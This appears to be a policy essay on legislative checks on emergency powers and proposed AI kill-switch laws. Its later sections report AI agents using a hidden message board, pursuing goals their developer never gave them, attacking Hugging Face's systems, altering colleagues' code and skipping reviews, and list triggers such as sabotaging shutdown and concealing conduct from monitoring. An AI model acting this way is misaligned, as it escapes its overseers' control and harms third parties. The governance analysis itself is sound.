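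On 11 March House Republicans passed a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day toward the committee's 15-day limit, so the limit never ran out. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) notes that the resolutions could then die in committee unless supporters found another way to bring them to the floor.

In April Republicans did the same for a second tariff emergency. They put the clause in a resolution setting the terms of debate on a budget measure (Congressional Record, 2025). To oppose the clause, a Republican would have had to vote against taking up the party's budget.

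The House could do this because the Constitution lets each chamber decide its own procedure, even when a statute sets out that procedure. Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* notes that a chamber may "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" a fast track. The Democratic majority had also switched off the deadlines for the border emergency in 2019, in the same rule that brought the first resolution to a vote. In June 2021 Democrats switched off the deadlines for a resolution by Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, to end the COVID-19 emergency. They had named only that resolution, so Gosar introduced an identical one two days later, and the House had to pass a broader rule.

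A fast track can therefore get a resolution past a hostile committee or Speaker, but not past a majority that votes to suspend the fast track. Avoiding a vote is harder in the Senate, which usually arranges its debates by unanimous consent, so a senator who wants the vote can object to any arrangement that avoids it. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, according to MS NOW's *Snubbing Trump, bipartisan group of senators votes against Canada tariffs*. Castanet's *Senate vote on nullifying tariffs on Canada demonstrates opposition* reported that the Senate did so again in October by 50–46, a day after passing a similar resolution on Brazil. The House did not have to take up any of the three resolutions.

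House Republicans renewed the block in September 2025 by 213 votes to 211, according to Reason. On 10 February 2026 their leaders tried to extend it to 31 July by including the extension in a rule for debating three unrelated bills, but the House rejected the rule 214–217. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that three Republicans voted with the Democrats. One of them, Kevin Kiley of California, said a rule was "not meant to smuggle in unrelated provisions".

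The next day the House voted 219–211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour. Trump warned that any Republican who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences" at election time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (2026). Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not allow tariffs.

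Speaker Mike Johnson had wanted members to wait for that ruling. He could fairly say that an earlier vote would not have ended the tariffs, because 219 votes fell 68 short of overriding a veto. But the block spared his members a recorded vote for eleven months while importers kept paying the tariffs. Trump's warning suggests he thought even a vote with no legal effect could hurt him.

### Ten votes on Iran

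The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Senate Democrats forced ten votes on the war in under four months. In the tenth, on 23 June, the Senate voted 50–48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had passed on 3 June, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*. It was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 War Powers Resolution to pass both chambers. It had no legal force because of *Chadha*, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

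A day later the Senate voted 50 to 47 to reject a joint resolution with nearly the same content. This one would have gone to Trump for his signature or veto. Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues (2026) report in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* that Trump had harangued Republican senators in person that day. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted yes on Tuesday and no on Wednesday, after a private briefing at the White House. Rand Paul of Kentucky also withdrew his support, saying he wanted to give Trump "more space and leverage" to negotiate, according to i24NEWS's *Republicans reverse vote blocking senate move to limit Trump's Iran power*.

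Some senators may find it easier to vote for a resolution that cannot take effect, but two votes that changed after a day of pressure are weak evidence of this. The House passed another concurrent resolution on 23 July, by 214–208. The Senate voted down a similar measure within hours and rejected a House-approved one on 24 September, according to Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* (2026).

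The 60-day limit did not end the war either. Even with the 30-day extension, it would have run out around the end of May. The administration said that a ceasefire had ended active hostilities and that the 1973 law was unconstitutional. An automatic limit works only if someone can enforce it, and courts have been reluctant to rule on wars, as Captain Smith found when he sued over the campaign against the Islamic State. An emergency order against a company is easier to challenge than a war, because once the power behind the order lapses, the company can ignore it and defend itself in court.

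### Bills to require approval

The ARTICLE ONE Act, a Senate bill of 2019, would have ended a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, reported that 18 Republican senators co-sponsored the bill and that a Senate committee passed it by voice vote. Thallam, who worked on the bill as a committee aide, later told senators that a vote of approval would give a president's response political legitimacy as well as limit his power.

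The bill exempted emergencies that a president declares under IEEPA, the 1977 law used mainly for economic sanctions. Of the 34 emergencies then in effect, 31 were IEEPA emergencies. The committee wanted to keep sanctions flexible, and Thallam recalled that its members debated only the bill's scope. To prevent evasion, the bill still required a vote if a president combined IEEPA with other emergency powers.

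The exemption is understandable, because without it Congress would have had to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes. But it would also have excluded much of what Congress has fought over since. The 30-day limit would have applied to the border wall emergency but probably not to the tariff emergencies of 2025, though the committee's version also changed some of the powers in IEEPA.

Another objection is that the votes might become routine, since the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies. But it also thought presidents might declare fewer emergencies or end them sooner, so the rule could have some effect before any vote. A hostile majority could also use the vote to end a necessary emergency or extract concessions. Thallam answered that a real emergency should be "fairly self-evident" and able to win support from both parties. That may be too optimistic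 for an AI incident whose cause is disputed.

Congress might also be unable to vote. After an attack that killed most of the House, special elections could take 49 days, but the emergency would lapse on day 30. Drafters could copy an exception in the War Powers Resolution, which suspends its 60-day limit if an attack on the United States physically prevents Congress from meeting.

The ARTICLE ONE Act never became law. The REPUBLIC Act, a later Senate bill, took the same approach, but the House was still voting under the old procedure in February 2026. Any version now in Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027. The president can also veto the reform itself, so its supporters need either a two-thirds vote in both chambers or a president willing to give up an advantage.

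### An AI order under export-control law

Lutnick's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would not have triggered any of these votes. The National Emergencies Act lets Congress end a declared emergency and the powers that depend on it, but Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which does not require an emergency. The order also did not involve troops. Congress can overturn agency regulations by a fast-track vote under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but that law excludes rules that apply to particular parties, so it probably would not cover a letter to one company.

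Whether Congress gets a vote can therefore depend on which statute the president uses. After the Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs, Trump imposed new ones on Canada under a law nearly a century old. Everett (2026), in *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs*, reported that individual senators cannot force a vote on tariffs imposed under that law. The Senate had voted twice against the earlier tariffs on Canada.

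A president could instead declare a national emergency over an AI system and use IEEPA, and Congress could then vote to end the emergency. But IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, which would be hard to show for an American company's model. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have exempted an emergency declared to use IEEPA from its 30-day limit.

The deadlines are also long for this kind of order. If a member had been able to introduce a resolution on 12 June, the first chamber would not have had to vote until 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls.

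Congress could include a faster vote in a law that lets the president shut down AI models. For example, an order could lapse after 30 days unless both chambers approved it, with a guaranteed vote in each by day 25. House leaders could still suspend their chamber's deadline, but they would gain much less by doing so, because a House rule cannot extend an order that has lapsed under the statute. However, a deadlock in Congress could then let a dangerous model come back online. If orders instead stood until Congress voted to end them, a deadlock could keep a harmless model switched off for as long as the president liked.

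## Deadlines for parliaments to confirm an emergency

In several countries, an emergency measure lapses unless parliament approves it by a deadline. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have created a similar deadline in the United States.

The table compares six countries. It shows Canada's rules for a public order emergency, France's 1955 law on states of emergency, and Spain's "state of alarm", the mildest of three levels in its constitution.

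| | Who starts it | Deadline | Majority | Extensions | If parliament refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cabinet | Ministers propose confirmation within 7 sitting days, with no deadline for the vote | Simple, in both Houses | 30 days at a time | It ends the same day |
| UK | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | 7 days after ministers present the regulations | Simple, in both Houses | None, but ministers can make new 30-day regulations | The regulations lapse |
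| France | Cabinet | 12 days | An ordinary law | As long as the law says | It ends after 12 days |
| Spain | Cabinet | 15 days | Simple, in the lower house | As long as the lower house allows | It ends after 15 days |
| South Africa | President | 21 days | Half of all members of the lower house, then 60 percent | 3 months at a time | It lapses |
| India | President, on the cabinet's written advice | 1 month | In each house, two-thirds of those voting and half of all members | 6 months at a time | It lapses |

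Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires debate to begin on the sitting day after ministers table their motion to confirm an emergency, but it sets no deadline for the vote. Only a vote against the emergency ends it early, so it stays in force while a House is still debating. Under the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of a minister laying them before Parliament. That period may start after the regulations take effect, and ministers can make new regulations after a refusal.

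India tightened its rule on confirming emergencies in 1978, after Indira Gandhi's emergency of 1975–77. Parliament had approved that emergency within a month, while many opposition members were in jail. A short deadline doesn't guarantee an independent decision. Azerbaijan's president must send an emergency decree to parliament within 24 hours, according to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, but that parliament has no effective opposition.

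### Canada's nine days

In January and February 2022, people protesting COVID-19 rules blocked streets around Parliament in Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. This let the government ban assemblies and tell banks to freeze protesters' assets, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026).

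| Date (2022) | Days from the declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | The government declares the emergency |
| 16 February | 2 | Ministers table the motion to confirm it |
| 17 February | 3 | The Commons begins its debate |
| 18 February | 4 | The Commons cancels its sitting as police move against the protest |
| 21 February | 7 | The Commons confirms the emergency, 185–151 |
| 23 February | 9 | The government ends the emergency before the Senate votes |

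Trudeau's Liberals had no majority and relied on the New Democrats, a smaller party. At least two Liberal MPs who had doubts said they voted yes because they understood it to be a confidence vote, so a defeat could have caused an election. By then police had largely cleared central Ottawa, so members were mainly deciding whether the government should keep the powers in case the trucks came back.

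The Senate was still debating when the government gave up the powers. If Canada had used the British rule and counted seven days from 16 February, the powers would have lapsed on the night of 22 February unless the Senate had approved them by then.

The Emergencies Act also requires an inquiry, which must report to Parliament within 360 days of the end of an emergency. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, reported one day before the deadline. He found that the government had met the legal threshold, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*.

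Two courts disagreed with him. The Federal Court ruled the declaration unlawful on 23 January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*. The appeal judges found that the government had no reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that ordinary law could not deal with the blockades. They noted that the government had requested a second threat assessment but declared the emergency before the assessment was ready, according to meadowlakeNOW. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that they also found violations of freedom of expression and of the protection against unreasonable searches.

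On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*. The legality of the nine-day emergency is still unsettled more than four and a half years later.

Other short-lived measures never get a ruling. Canadian courts dismissed challenges to a vaccine requirement for travellers as moot because the government had already withdrawn it, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeals by Peckford and Bernier*.

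### Extensions in France and Spain

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during terrorist attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government could then search homes and confine people to a fixed address without a judge's permission. Extending the emergency beyond 12 days required a law, and within a week the National Assembly passed one by 551–6 and the Senate by 336–0. The law extended the emergency for three months and made it easier to confine people.

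Parliament extended the emergency five more times. Ministers cited new threats, a football tournament and the coming elections. On 14 July 2016 Hollande said he would let the emergency end that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The government asked for three more months, and Parliament amended the proposal to six.

The deadline had forced Parliament to vote on the emergency six times by the time it ended on 1 November 2017, after nearly two years. But a law signed two days earlier moved milder versions of several powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship and restrict suspects' movements, though they now needed a judge's permission to search a home. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the expiry and then made most of them permanent in 2021.

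Spain's government declared a state of alarm over COVID-19 on 14 March 2020 and confined most people to their homes. The lower house extended it six times, until 21 June. In July 2021, sixteen months after the decree, the Constitutional Court ruled by 6–5 that the confinement had suspended freedom of movement rather than limited it, so the government should have declared a "state of exception", which needs the lower house's approval before it starts. The court annulled fines for breaking the rules, but the confinement had already ended.

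A second ruling, in October 2021, concerned the lower house's own decision a year earlier to extend a new state of alarm for six months in a single vote. The extension passed with 194 in favour, 53 against and 99 abstaining. An approval vote is a weak check if members can approve everything in advance, and the court held by 6–4 that they could not give up control for that long, particularly when they did not know which restrictions regional leaders would impose.

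### How often parliaments refuse

Outright refusals seem to be rare. In most parliamentary systems the government has a majority, and an MP debating Britain's Civil Contingencies Act said that Parliament would normally be expected to approve emergency regulations (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2004). The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) reports that ministers have never used the Act's emergency powers, so this expectation is untested in Britain.

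In February 2021, the Czech lower house refused to extend the country's pandemic emergency, but the government declared a new one within days at the request of regional governors. South Korea's Assembly also voted down martial law in 2024.

The best-known comparative research counts emergencies and violations of the law rather than parliamentary votes. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) found that 115 of 853 declared emergencies, about 13 percent, were unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber had to approve them. A simple explanation is that every extra requirement gives a government another rule to break, although it could also mean that such votes do harm.

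*This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes how Serbia broke such a rule in 2020. Serbia's constitution requires parliament to confirm an emergency. Four days before declaring one, the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, and then argued that parliament could not meet. Parliament did not meet until late April, about six weeks after the declaration.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more common in democracies and in countries with a stronger rule of law. The link with the rule of law is surprising, but governments that usually obey detailed rules may have been more likely to break one when in a hurry.

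Law professors Ginsburg and Versteeg are more optimistic. In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, they challenge the view that only the executive can respond to a sudden crisis. They surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against governments also show how often governments tried to exceed their powers. Both could be right, since courts can stop a government from exceeding its powers only after it has tried to do so.

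### Restraint without refusal

A vote may restrain a government even if the government expects to win. In May 2020 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, wanted to extend the state of alarm for about a month. He led a minority government and settled for 15 days to get the votes of a small opposition party. The lower house approved the shorter extension, so a count of refusals would not reflect his concession.

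Canada is a less certain example. One MP who supported Trudeau's emergency declaration told the Commons that she would be willing to revoke the measures if she saw overreach, according to openparliament.ca. Her threat was credible because any 20 MPs can force a debate on revocation within three sitting days. The government ended the emergency two days after the Commons vote, but the protest was already over, so it is hard to tell whether the coming Senate vote influenced the decision.

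If approval votes deter governments from declaring emergencies, countries with harder procedures should declare fewer. Bjørnskov and Voigt had found this pattern in earlier data, but in the first wave of the pandemic, the extra power a government would gain predicted whether it declared an emergency, while the difficulty of declaring one did not. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, though their estimates show that governments with more recorded infections were more likely to declare an emergency.

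Governments may also avoid the vote by using a different law. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79 percent declared an emergency. Where leaders had strong decree powers, the share was 41 or 60 percent, depending on how much an emergency would have added to those powers. India imposed a national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. South Africa used a disaster law that let a minister renew the restrictions every month, and renewed them for two years without the votes that a state of emergency requires.

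British ministers also avoided the seven-day rule in 2020. They locked down England under a public health law with a longer deadline, and MPs first voted on the restrictions 39 days after ministers made them. The Cabinet Office defends relying on laws for particular sectors on the grounds that Parliament has already examined them and officials know how they work. But the UK's COVID-19 inquiry recommended considering whether the 2004 Act could be used until Parliament passes a more specific law.

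### A shutdown that takes 48 hours

Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre near London starts disrupting bank payments on a Friday night. The 2004 Act's definition of an emergency includes disruption of the supply of money, so ministers could probably use the Act. At 9 a.m. on Saturday they order the operator to switch off the servers and delete every copy of the model. The operator finishes by 9 a.m. on Monday. Ministers lay the regulations before Parliament that day, and both Houses have until the following Sunday night to approve them.

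If Parliament refuses to approve the regulations, they lapse, but the Act provides that this does not affect "anything done" under them beforehand. An operator could therefore turn its servers back on, but it would not get back a model it had lost under the regulations.

| Done in the first 48 hours | What Parliament can still decide on day seven | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| The operator switches off the model | Whether the model stays off, and for whom | A week of lost service |
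| The operator deletes every copy | Whether ministers can order more deletions | The loss of the model and of any evidence in it |
| Officials copy the developer's logs | Who may use the logs, and for how long | What officials have already read or passed on |

Payment for the losses would be a separate dispute, because the Act allows ministers to order the destruction of property "with or without compensation". Canada's Emergencies Act has a compensation scheme with a right of appeal.

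The vote would matter much more if ministers wanted to keep the model off for a month. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a vote on day seven would have come with more than half of the shutdown left. The British Act also lets the two Houses amend the regulations, so they could, for example, let hospitals use the model again while keeping it off for everyone else.

Ministers could also cancel the order on day three and never face a vote, or issue a new one every weekend. A shutdown law could prevent this by requiring a vote even on a cancelled order and forbidding a second order against the same system without approval. It could also require an inquiry, as Canada's emergency law does. A late finding that an order was unlawful would not restore a deleted model, but it might deter the next minister. In *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, an opinion piece supporting the groups that challenged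 the Canadian emergency, Eyre argues for continuing their lawsuit because of this deterrent effect.

Drafters could also treat deleting a model differently from switching it off. A minister could order a shutdown without Parliament's approval, but the operator would keep a sealed copy of the model until Parliament had voted. This would not work if the copy might escape or if nobody could secure it. In that case, someone outside the government would have to check the deletion order before the operator carried it out.

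In February 2004 Patrick Mercer, a Conservative MP, proposed an amendment that would have sent emergency regulations to a small committee of senior members from both Houses before the regulations went to Parliament (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). The Act contains no such committee. Canada has a review committee whose members swear an oath of secrecy, but it examines orders only after ministers have made them. For an AI shutdown, a few members with security clearance could join a call on Saturday morning. They could still stop the deletion, though they would have little to go on besides the minister's account.

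## Emergency laws drafted before the emergency

A legislature can write an emergency law before an emergency. It can enact a *standing power*, which officials can use within hours, or an *activated power*, which they may use only after the legislature votes to switch it on. It can also prepare a *standby bill*, which grants no authority until it passes.

| | Standing power | Activated power | Standby bill |
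|---|---|---|---|
| Work done beforehand | Drafting and enactment | Drafting and enactment | Drafting |
| Work left for the emergency | An official gives an order | A yes-or-no vote, then an order | Every stage of a bill, then an order |
| Shortest likely time | Hours | A day, if members can meet | A day in Britain, about a week in the US Senate if one member objects |
| Main risk of abuse | Officials use it for purposes nobody foresaw | A majority activates it on weak evidence | Officials wait for an occasion to pass it |

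Germany has several emergency powers that normally take effect only when the Bundestag activates them. Its laws on emergency transport, food and labour date from the 1960s, and the government can normally use them only after two-thirds of those voting in the Bundestag find that the country faces a "state of tension", a serious threat from abroad. In March 2020 the Bundestag used a similar design against COVID-19, giving the health minister special powers that applied only while it found that there was an epidemic of national importance. From 2021 each finding lasted three months unless the Bundestag renewed it. In November 2021, despite record infections, a new majority let the finding lapse, a decision no president could veto, and passed narrower rules in its place.

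The US Congress could activate a power by joint resolution, and a president who wanted the power would sign it. Congress would also need a fast-track procedure for the vote. Without one, a single senator could delay the vote for as long as they could delay an ordinary bill.

A standby bill gives officials no power to misuse until legislators pass it, but legislators may pass it for a poor reason. President Johnson's officials drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia months before the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to approve one.

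### Two detention bills kept in reserve

In January 2011 the British government let the maximum time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge fall from 28 days to 14. Police had held only 11 people for longer than 14 days since 2006, and none since 2007. Ministers thought a complicated plot might still require 28 days, so in February they published two short draft bills that would restore the longer limit for three months. They prepared two because Parliament was already changing the law the bills would amend.

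A joint committee of MPs and peers agreed that police might need the extra time to hold suspects, but it doubted that Parliament could grant it properly during a live case. If police arrested a group on 1 August, in the summer recess, and realized on 11 August that they could not finish investigating by the 15th, ministers would have four days to recall both Houses and pass the bill. Members would be debating a law for people already in custody. Ministers might prejudice a trial by explaining the evidence, but without that explanation members would have to trust them. Parliament could not pass the bill at all while it was dissolved for an election.

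The committee preferred to let the home secretary extend the limit by order, with safeguards. Ministers kept the standby bills for most situations but accepted the committee's point about elections, and a 2012 law allows such an order while Parliament is dissolved. No government introduced the standby bills in the following decade, so the committee's doubts about them have not been tested.

A standby shutdown bill would have the same trouble with recesses and elections. Secrecy would also be a problem, because a minister might be unable to describe the weakness a model was exploiting without helping others exploit it. But publishing the drafts was useful, because the committee found the gap around elections while ministers still had time to close it.

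### The influenza draft behind the Coronavirus Act

The Coronavirus Act 2020 drew on a bill that British officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic after a 2016 rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus. Ministers introduced the coronavirus bill on 19 March 2020. The Commons passed it on 23 March and the Lords on 25 March, and it became law that evening. It had 102 sections and 29 schedules, too much to draft well in a week.

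The earlier influenza draft helped most with practical matters that would arise in almost any pandemic. The Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly, simplified the registration of deaths and allowed more court hearings by video. Officials had also worked on the influenza draft with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose powers it would affect.

Britain's planning for influenza helped much less with the problems particular to COVID-19. Planners had paid little attention to ordering a whole population to stay at home, and ministers imposed England's lockdown under a 1984 public health law. The influenza plans also had no scheme like furlough, in which the state paid most of the wages of workers sent home.

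Some of the powers prepared for the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 turned out to be unnecessary. The Act would have let one doctor instead of two recommend detaining a mental health patient, but ministers never brought that change into force in England. Police misunderstood other parts of the Act. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed 44 cases that police had charged under it and found that all 44 charges were wrong, because the powers applied only to people who might be infectious.

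Preparing the influenza draft in advance saved officials time, but ministers had not published it for scrutiny, although they had published the detention bills. Members of Parliament therefore saw more than 300 pages for the first time four days before the Commons debate. They obtained a Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary powers should continue, but members could only accept or reject the powers as a whole.

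Drafters could prepare rules for backups, compensation and preserving evidence long before anybody knows which AI system will fail. Hospitals, for example, will need a backup if officials switch off a model they rely on, whatever the model has done.

### What H.R. 9917 would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was close to a standby bill. The copy on Ted Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Lieu evidently had most or all of the text before the public knew about the incident, though Reason reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

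| | Terms of H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Triggers | Sabotage of a shutdown instruction; unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment from monitoring; a "loss-of-control scenario" |
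| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Possible orders | Stop the system from answering requests, cut off some or all users, or shut it down |
| The company's duties | Preserve the model and its records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it has obeyed |
| Appeals | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
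| Maximum fines | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| Role of Congress | It receives a report, with no deadline |
| Time limit on an order | None |

The loss-of-control trigger is the broadest. It applies when a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it requires no harm. Miller, whose company sells AI security, wrote that the company had caught its own AI agents changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. If a covered model had been running those agents, a secretary could probably have called that a loss of control. The main protection against the trigger's use in trivial cases is that an order must be proportionate.

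The power is narrow in that the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. Strong evidence that one is about to occur would not be enough. The bill mentions measures for a "credible risk", such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability, but these appear in a list of things the secretary must consider when writing rules about what companies must be *able* to do.

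The secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement. The bill would let the secretary give orders from the day it became law. However, companies would not have to build a way to carry out those orders until the department issued rules, which would be due 90 days after enactment.

A company that appealed to the secretary on the last permitted day might not get an answer until day seven, and if the secretary did nothing, the appeal would fail. The order would stay in force during the appeal. The company could go straight to court instead, but its petition would not automatically suspend the order either.

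The fines are large for a company near the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to disobey for some time. The secretary must also give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it. In an emergency, the government would probably do better to ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which the bill also allows.

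A secretary could keep a model offline for years without a vote in Congress if the courts agreed. Congress could end the order only by passing another law.

### The bill and the incidents of 2026

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) claimed that the bill would address the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

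The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the secretary might have had no power to respond to the breach, which began during a test. Anadolu Agency reached the same conclusion. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's production systems were outside OpenAI's controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test was still running while the agents attacked. Both readings are reasonable, and the secretary might have had to give an order without knowing which one a court would accept.

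The bill's limit to systems offered to others, Broadband Breakfast's second doubt, seems to apply more to companies than to individual models. OpenAI offers systems commercially, and an AI system counts as covered technology if its development used enough computing power, even if outsiders can't use it. So once OpenAI qualified as a covered company, an order could probably reach its unreleased models too.

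The revenue test could be harder to meet. The company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means one particular model, no model released in 2026 could qualify its developer before 2027, by which time the developer might have replaced it. Officials would argue that the phrase covers all of a company's large models together. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words.

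If the breach passed those tests, the triggers would have been easy to satisfy. The agents had used a hidden message board and pursued a goal OpenAI had not given them, so the secretary would not have needed to show any deaths or damage.

The secretary would also have to find out in time. A company has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a covered incident.

| If OpenAI's awareness dated from | Latest date for its report |
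|---|---|
| 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm | 12 July |
| 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled an internal software store | 20 July |
| 21 July, when OpenAI publicly took responsibility | 5 August |

The attack began in the week after 7 July. Only the first date would have led to a report at about that time, and the testing exclusion gave OpenAI a good argument that nothing in June required one. The last date would have led to a report 20 days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. California's 2025 law allows 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours for those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's allows 72 hours. A federal law meant for emergencies could at least require a short first notice within a day.

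The June order concerned what people might do with Fable's hacking skills. Nobody had reported 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and the model had not resisted its developer. The secretary could perhaps have called it a loss of control when a user tricked the model into doing something Anthropic had not intended, but that would have stretched the new law much as Lutnick stretched the old one.

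### False assurance and misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a mandatory kill switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The bill's supporters answer that no federal standard exists. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees a developer can shut down its own malfunctioning system.

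Steinhauser is right about the gap, but the bill only partly fills it. The bill does not itself require a company to test its shutdown mechanism before an emergency, and officials have to check compliance only after they have given an order. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its mechanism does not work. The secretary could fix this by requiring regular tests in the department's rules.

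Thierer's other main worry is misuse, particularly against speech. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" that failed partly because critics feared government control of the internet could threaten speech. One clause in H.R. 9917 lends some support to this objection. After a covered incident, an order may require a company to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or even the company's terms of service. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the clause does not require the account holder to have been involved in it.

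The sponsors can point to court review and to the consultation with other departments. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared a shutdown requirement to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. That comparison addresses Thierer's concern about innovation but not the concern about abuse. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but people who want developers to have an off switch may not want the secretary of homeland security to decide when they use it.

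Congress could require companies to build and test a shutdown mechanism now, but let the secretary order its use only after Congress votes to activate that power. The US military draft is a precedent. The government keeps a register of young men, but the president cannot conscript them unless Congress passes a new law. Requiring a vote would reduce the risk of misuse but delay the response by at least a day, which might be too long for an attack that spreads over a weekend. To cover that gap, Congress could give the secretary a standing power to issue orders lasting 72 hours.

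### The British clauses

Alex Sobel's amendment to the UK's cyber bill would have allowed ministers to shut down data centres or the AI systems they host. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Eleven other MPs backed the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

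The text published by UK Parliament differs from Lieu's bill in several ways:

- The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in a relevant network, and that the failure posed a "catastrophic risk". Nobody would have to have died first.
- Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises.
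- A data centre could restart only after it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.
- The High Court could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, which H.R. 9917 does not provide.
- The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but Parliament would not vote on the shutdown.

The exercises would make a false sense of security less likely. But the amendment, like Lieu's bill, set no time limit on a shutdown. It also covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, so a developer's internal test model might fall outside it. Ministers would have had to make regulations before they could use the shutdown power. Both drafts were written before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach, and both are designed mainly for danger from a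 product already in use.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", as Kelly reported. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) had reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. A week later the government rejected the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere.

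That is a fair objection to blocking access to an American model, but it is much weaker if a model is attacking hospitals from servers in Slough, because a minister could stop the attack by having those servers switched off.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot raised a different objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organizations use thousands of models and connected services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He also argued that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents disclosed in 2026, which he blamed on poor configuration and monitoring. He may be right about prevention, but an emergency power is meant for incidents that prevention has missed. His preferred remedy, revoking one agent's passwords and network access, would be a sensible first step in a graduated order.

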